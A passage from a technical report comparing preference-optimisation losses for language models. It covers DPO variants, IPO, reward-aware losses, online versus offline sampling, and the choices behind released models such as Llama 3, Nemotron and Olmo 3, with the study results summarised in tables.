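|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. Because improving the preferred answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers, Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. When they held the gap roughly constant and improved the preferred answers, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the same preferred answers and widened the gap, it rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

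Their theory offers only partial support. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of preferred and rejected answers to a prompt, and suppose that each pair contains one independent draw from each. The minimum of DPO's loss is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a beta of 0.1, an answer that appears twice as often among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. The preferred and rejected distributions have equal and opposite effects in this formula. Pan and colleagues derive their asymmetry from answers that are almost never preferred, because the ratio for these is near zero however often they are rejected. According to another of their theorems, training doesn't change the probability of an answer missing from the data. The experiments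 on likelihood displacement showed that this can't be true of a language model.

A simpler explanation is that the model was learning to imitate answers much better than its own. SFT on the best answers, with no rejected answers, reached 35.8%, almost the same as DPO's 36.5%, though DPO's lead was larger on other tests, such as TruthfulQA (62.2% against 57.1%). If this explanation is right, the finding may not carry over to a model that is already strong. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO made Llama 3 8B Instruct worse when the preferred answers were new ones from GPT-4 Turbo.

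Other researchers put more weight on the rejected answer. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared 21 ways of building pairs from a model's scored answers and found that the best rejected answer was about two standard deviations below the prompt's average reward. Lambert cites work arguing that the contrast within a pair matters more than which models wrote the answers, so a developer can pair an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The developers of Olmo 3 used this idea. These studies disagree about which half of the pair matters more, but the differences Pan and colleagues measured between pairings are several times larger than those between well-tuned pairwise losses.

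### Why fresh answers change what a loss learns

In the three-word example of displacement, probability moved to "Yes", an answer that nobody had judged. If the model had supplied new answers as it trained, "Yes" would soon have appeared in the comparisons, lost to "No", and become less likely again. Researchers call training online if the model keeps supplying answers as it trains, and offline if the dataset is fixed.

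The source of the answers can also change a loss's effect. Pan and colleagues considered DPO with fixed preferred answers and rejected answers sampled from the current policy. When the margins are near zero, every pair's gradient has a weight of about one half. Because probabilities add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own answers. The downward pushes on the rejected answers therefore cancel on average, leaving SFT on the preferred answers plus a mild pull towards the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO had a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for SFT.

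Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. IPO's best policy depends on $q(y)$, the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer from the source that supplied the data, so changing the source changes $q$ and therefore the best policy.

In an invented example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The reference model gives all three the same probability, and beta is 0.1.

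| Source of the answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 55% | 33% | 12% |

A beats both other answers, but IPO favours B when most of the data comes from the weak answer C, because B beats C more often than A does. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such preferences because, given the first and third percentages, A would have to beat C 99.3% of the time. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on where the data comes from if that model holds, the data covers every answer, and the policy can express the solution.

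With IPO, the source of the sampled answers matters even when the ranking is clear. If the three answers have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and $-3$, comparisons with the worst answer hardly separate the two good ones, since both nearly always win. IPO's gap between the log-ratios of the two good answers is 0.3 when 90% of the sampled answers are the worst one, and 2.1 when 90% are split evenly between the two good ones. Sampling from an improving policy therefore sharpens the choice among good answers, but it also reduces variety.

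Repeating the process can magnify these effects. Chen and colleagues let the policy from one round supply a share $\lambda$ of the next round's answers, and let the reference model follow the policy to a degree $\alpha$, where 0 means a fixed reference model and 1 means replacing it every round. Suppose that three answers beat each other in a circle, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. In this report's notation, the policy then oscillates forever if

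$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

With a fixed reference model, fully fresh answers and a 60% win rate, this happens when beta is below about 0.058. Replacing the reference model every round makes it happen at any beta. If the preferences instead form a clear ranking, replacing the model every round drives all the probability to the top answer.

They found similar behaviour in simulations with preferences derived from human ratings, and extended the analysis to DPO. But the simulated policies chose among only four answers, so the results are weak evidence of how soon a language model would run into these problems.

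### Online against offline training

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and other researchers at Google DeepMind trained models online and offline with the same IPO loss to find out how much fresh answers help. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges, but the online runs had no access to it during training. Instead, a smaller preference model, trained on the same labels that the offline runs used, judged the new answers, so the online runs had no extra human feedback.

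Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers then tested several explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them offline. This closed little of the gap, except on the Chatbot Arena data.
- **Better answers.** Offline training on answers from the finished online policy barely improved on the SFT model, although those answers were very good.
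- **Better ranking.** The offline models were better at telling which answer in the dataset people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers.
- **Larger models.** The gap narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters, but didn't close.

The second result is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' result. The most useful offline data included at least one answer from the SFT model in each pair, so a model may learn relatively little from excellent answers if both answers in a pair are far from anything it would write. Shuffling the online data a little did no harm, which suggests the answers can be slightly out of date.

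In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights. They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the answers to general instructions.

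| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Even the offline runs used answers from the starting model, so the further gains come from generating new answers as the model changes. Updating every 100 steps was enough in mathematics (58.9%) but made training on general instructions unstable. The 5-point gain in mathematics is the safer estimate of the benefit, because a program can check the answers. The 30-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 may be partly due to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher and the benchmark's correction for length doesn't fully offset.

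Sampling new answers during training helps only if they are judged well. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, used one large reward model both to label the data and to score the trained models. When that model also judged the new answers in online training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat its SFT version 77.9% of the time on the AlpacaEval prompts. With a reward model learned from the preference pairs instead, the win rate was 58.5%, well below offline DPO's 71.6%. At 70 billion parameters, the three win rates were 85.5%, 52.2% and 82.2%. The DeepMind models did gain from a reward model learned from the training pairs, so the benefit must depend on how good the reward model is and how strongly training exploits its errors.

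### Whether fresh answers narrow the gap between losses

If some variants repair damage that a fixed dataset causes, training on fresh answers from the model should make them less necessary. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to DPO brought no benefit in online or semi-online training on mathematics, which they attribute to the preferred answers not losing much probability in the first place. Neither averaging DPO's loss over all pairs of right and wrong answers nor combining it with GRPO's loss made a clear difference.

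Sun and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their reward-aware loss uses how much the two rewards differ as well as which is higher. For a pair with rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, it sets a target margin $t=\eta\,(r_w-r_l)$, where $\eta$ is a scale. One version measures the distance between the margin $m$ and the target as a KL divergence between the chances of winning they predict, $\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(m)$. Another measures it as $\tfrac12(m-t)^2$. At a target of 3 and a margin of $-3$, the KL version pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.9 and the squared version with a strength of 6. The table compares the two versions, each extended to four answers per prompt, by win rate against the SFT model on the AlpacaEval prompts.

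| Model | Answers | KL version | Squared version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Offline | 72.3% | 63.8% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Online | 77.9% | 74.8% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Offline | 81.0% | 73.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Online | 85.5% | 76.1% | 9.4 |

Fresh answers narrowed the gap at 8B but widened it slightly at 70B, where each figure comes from a single run. So better sampling doesn't make every loss equally good. The same study compared offline losses at 70B, a much larger scale than in most published comparisons. After tuning, the win rates were 82.2% for DPO, 77.0% for SimPO and 68.2% for KTO. The difference between DPO and SimPO could be chance, but KTO's 14-point deficit seems unlikely to be, and KTO also trailed by 9 points at 8B. The reward model that labelled the data also judged the answers, so these figures measure how well each loss optimizes for that model's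 scores, not how much people like the answers.

Repeating the whole procedure made more difference than choosing among the good losses. After three rounds of online training with the KL version, the 70B model's win rate reached 93.8%.

### What the developers of released models chose

Companies that release models have usually kept DPO's basic loss and made small changes to it:

| Model | Preference training |
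|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO with an SFT term, and with formatting tokens left out of the loss |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Reward-aware loss, KL version, on fixed pairs |
| SmolLM 3 (July 2025) | DPO on reasoning traces, by Lambert's account |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | DPO on reasoning traces |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Length-normalised DPO on partly fresh data |
| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | DPO combined with Binary Classifier Optimization, a pointwise method |

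*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains both of Meta's changes. Formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other. Meta's researchers suspected that this conflict made training unstable. The SFT term, with a weight of 0.2, keeps the format intact and stops the preferred answers from losing probability. Meta also trained mainly on the newest preference data, which it collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so its offline training had some of the advantages of fresh sampling.

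According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. Llama 3 models have up to 405 billion parameters, so this is good evidence that DPO works at scale. Because the comparison was with PPO, it doesn't show that DPO with these two changes beats IPO, SimPO or any other variant.

NVIDIA's case shows that a developer's choice of loss proves little by itself. NVIDIA chose a reward-aware loss for Nemotron-4 because DPO ignores how much better the preferred answer is. When Sun and colleagues later compared the two losses on fixed pairs, the reward-aware loss had a win rate of 72.8% and DPO 71.6% at 8B, but at 70B the reward-aware loss had 80.9% and DPO 82.2%. They still recommend the reward-aware loss for offline training, but these figures are no reason to prefer it to DPO. NVIDIA itself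 used a reinforcement-learning method for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and returned to DPO, combined with another loss, for Nemotron 3.

Length normalisation has somewhat stronger support. It was the most useful single change in the RainbowPO tests, and the developers of both Tülu 3 and LFM2 adopted it. Their adoption is weak evidence on its own, since developers copy published recipes.

### Whether reinforcement learning has displaced DPO

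Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, observes that DPO now seldom comes up in discussions of the most capable models. He suggests that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have enough engineers to use methods that can do better. He thinks DPO works well when the training data comes from many different teacher models, as it did for Olmo 3, and may add less in a cleaner pipeline. He presents these explanations as hypotheses, and leading companies publish too little about their training for others to test them.

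Developers who publish their methods often use DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. LFM2's developers ran length-normalised DPO first and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. DPO takes little compute and can learn from comparisons that a program can't check, such as which of two explanations is clearer.

The results of Lanchantin and colleagues also suggest that the fixed dataset limits offline DPO more than the loss does. With fresh answers, DPO matched GRPO in mathematics and beat it on AlpacaEval 2. DPO also needs only two answers per prompt in each training step, which saves memory. Sun and colleagues still consider offline training competitive for a developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons and no reliable reward model.
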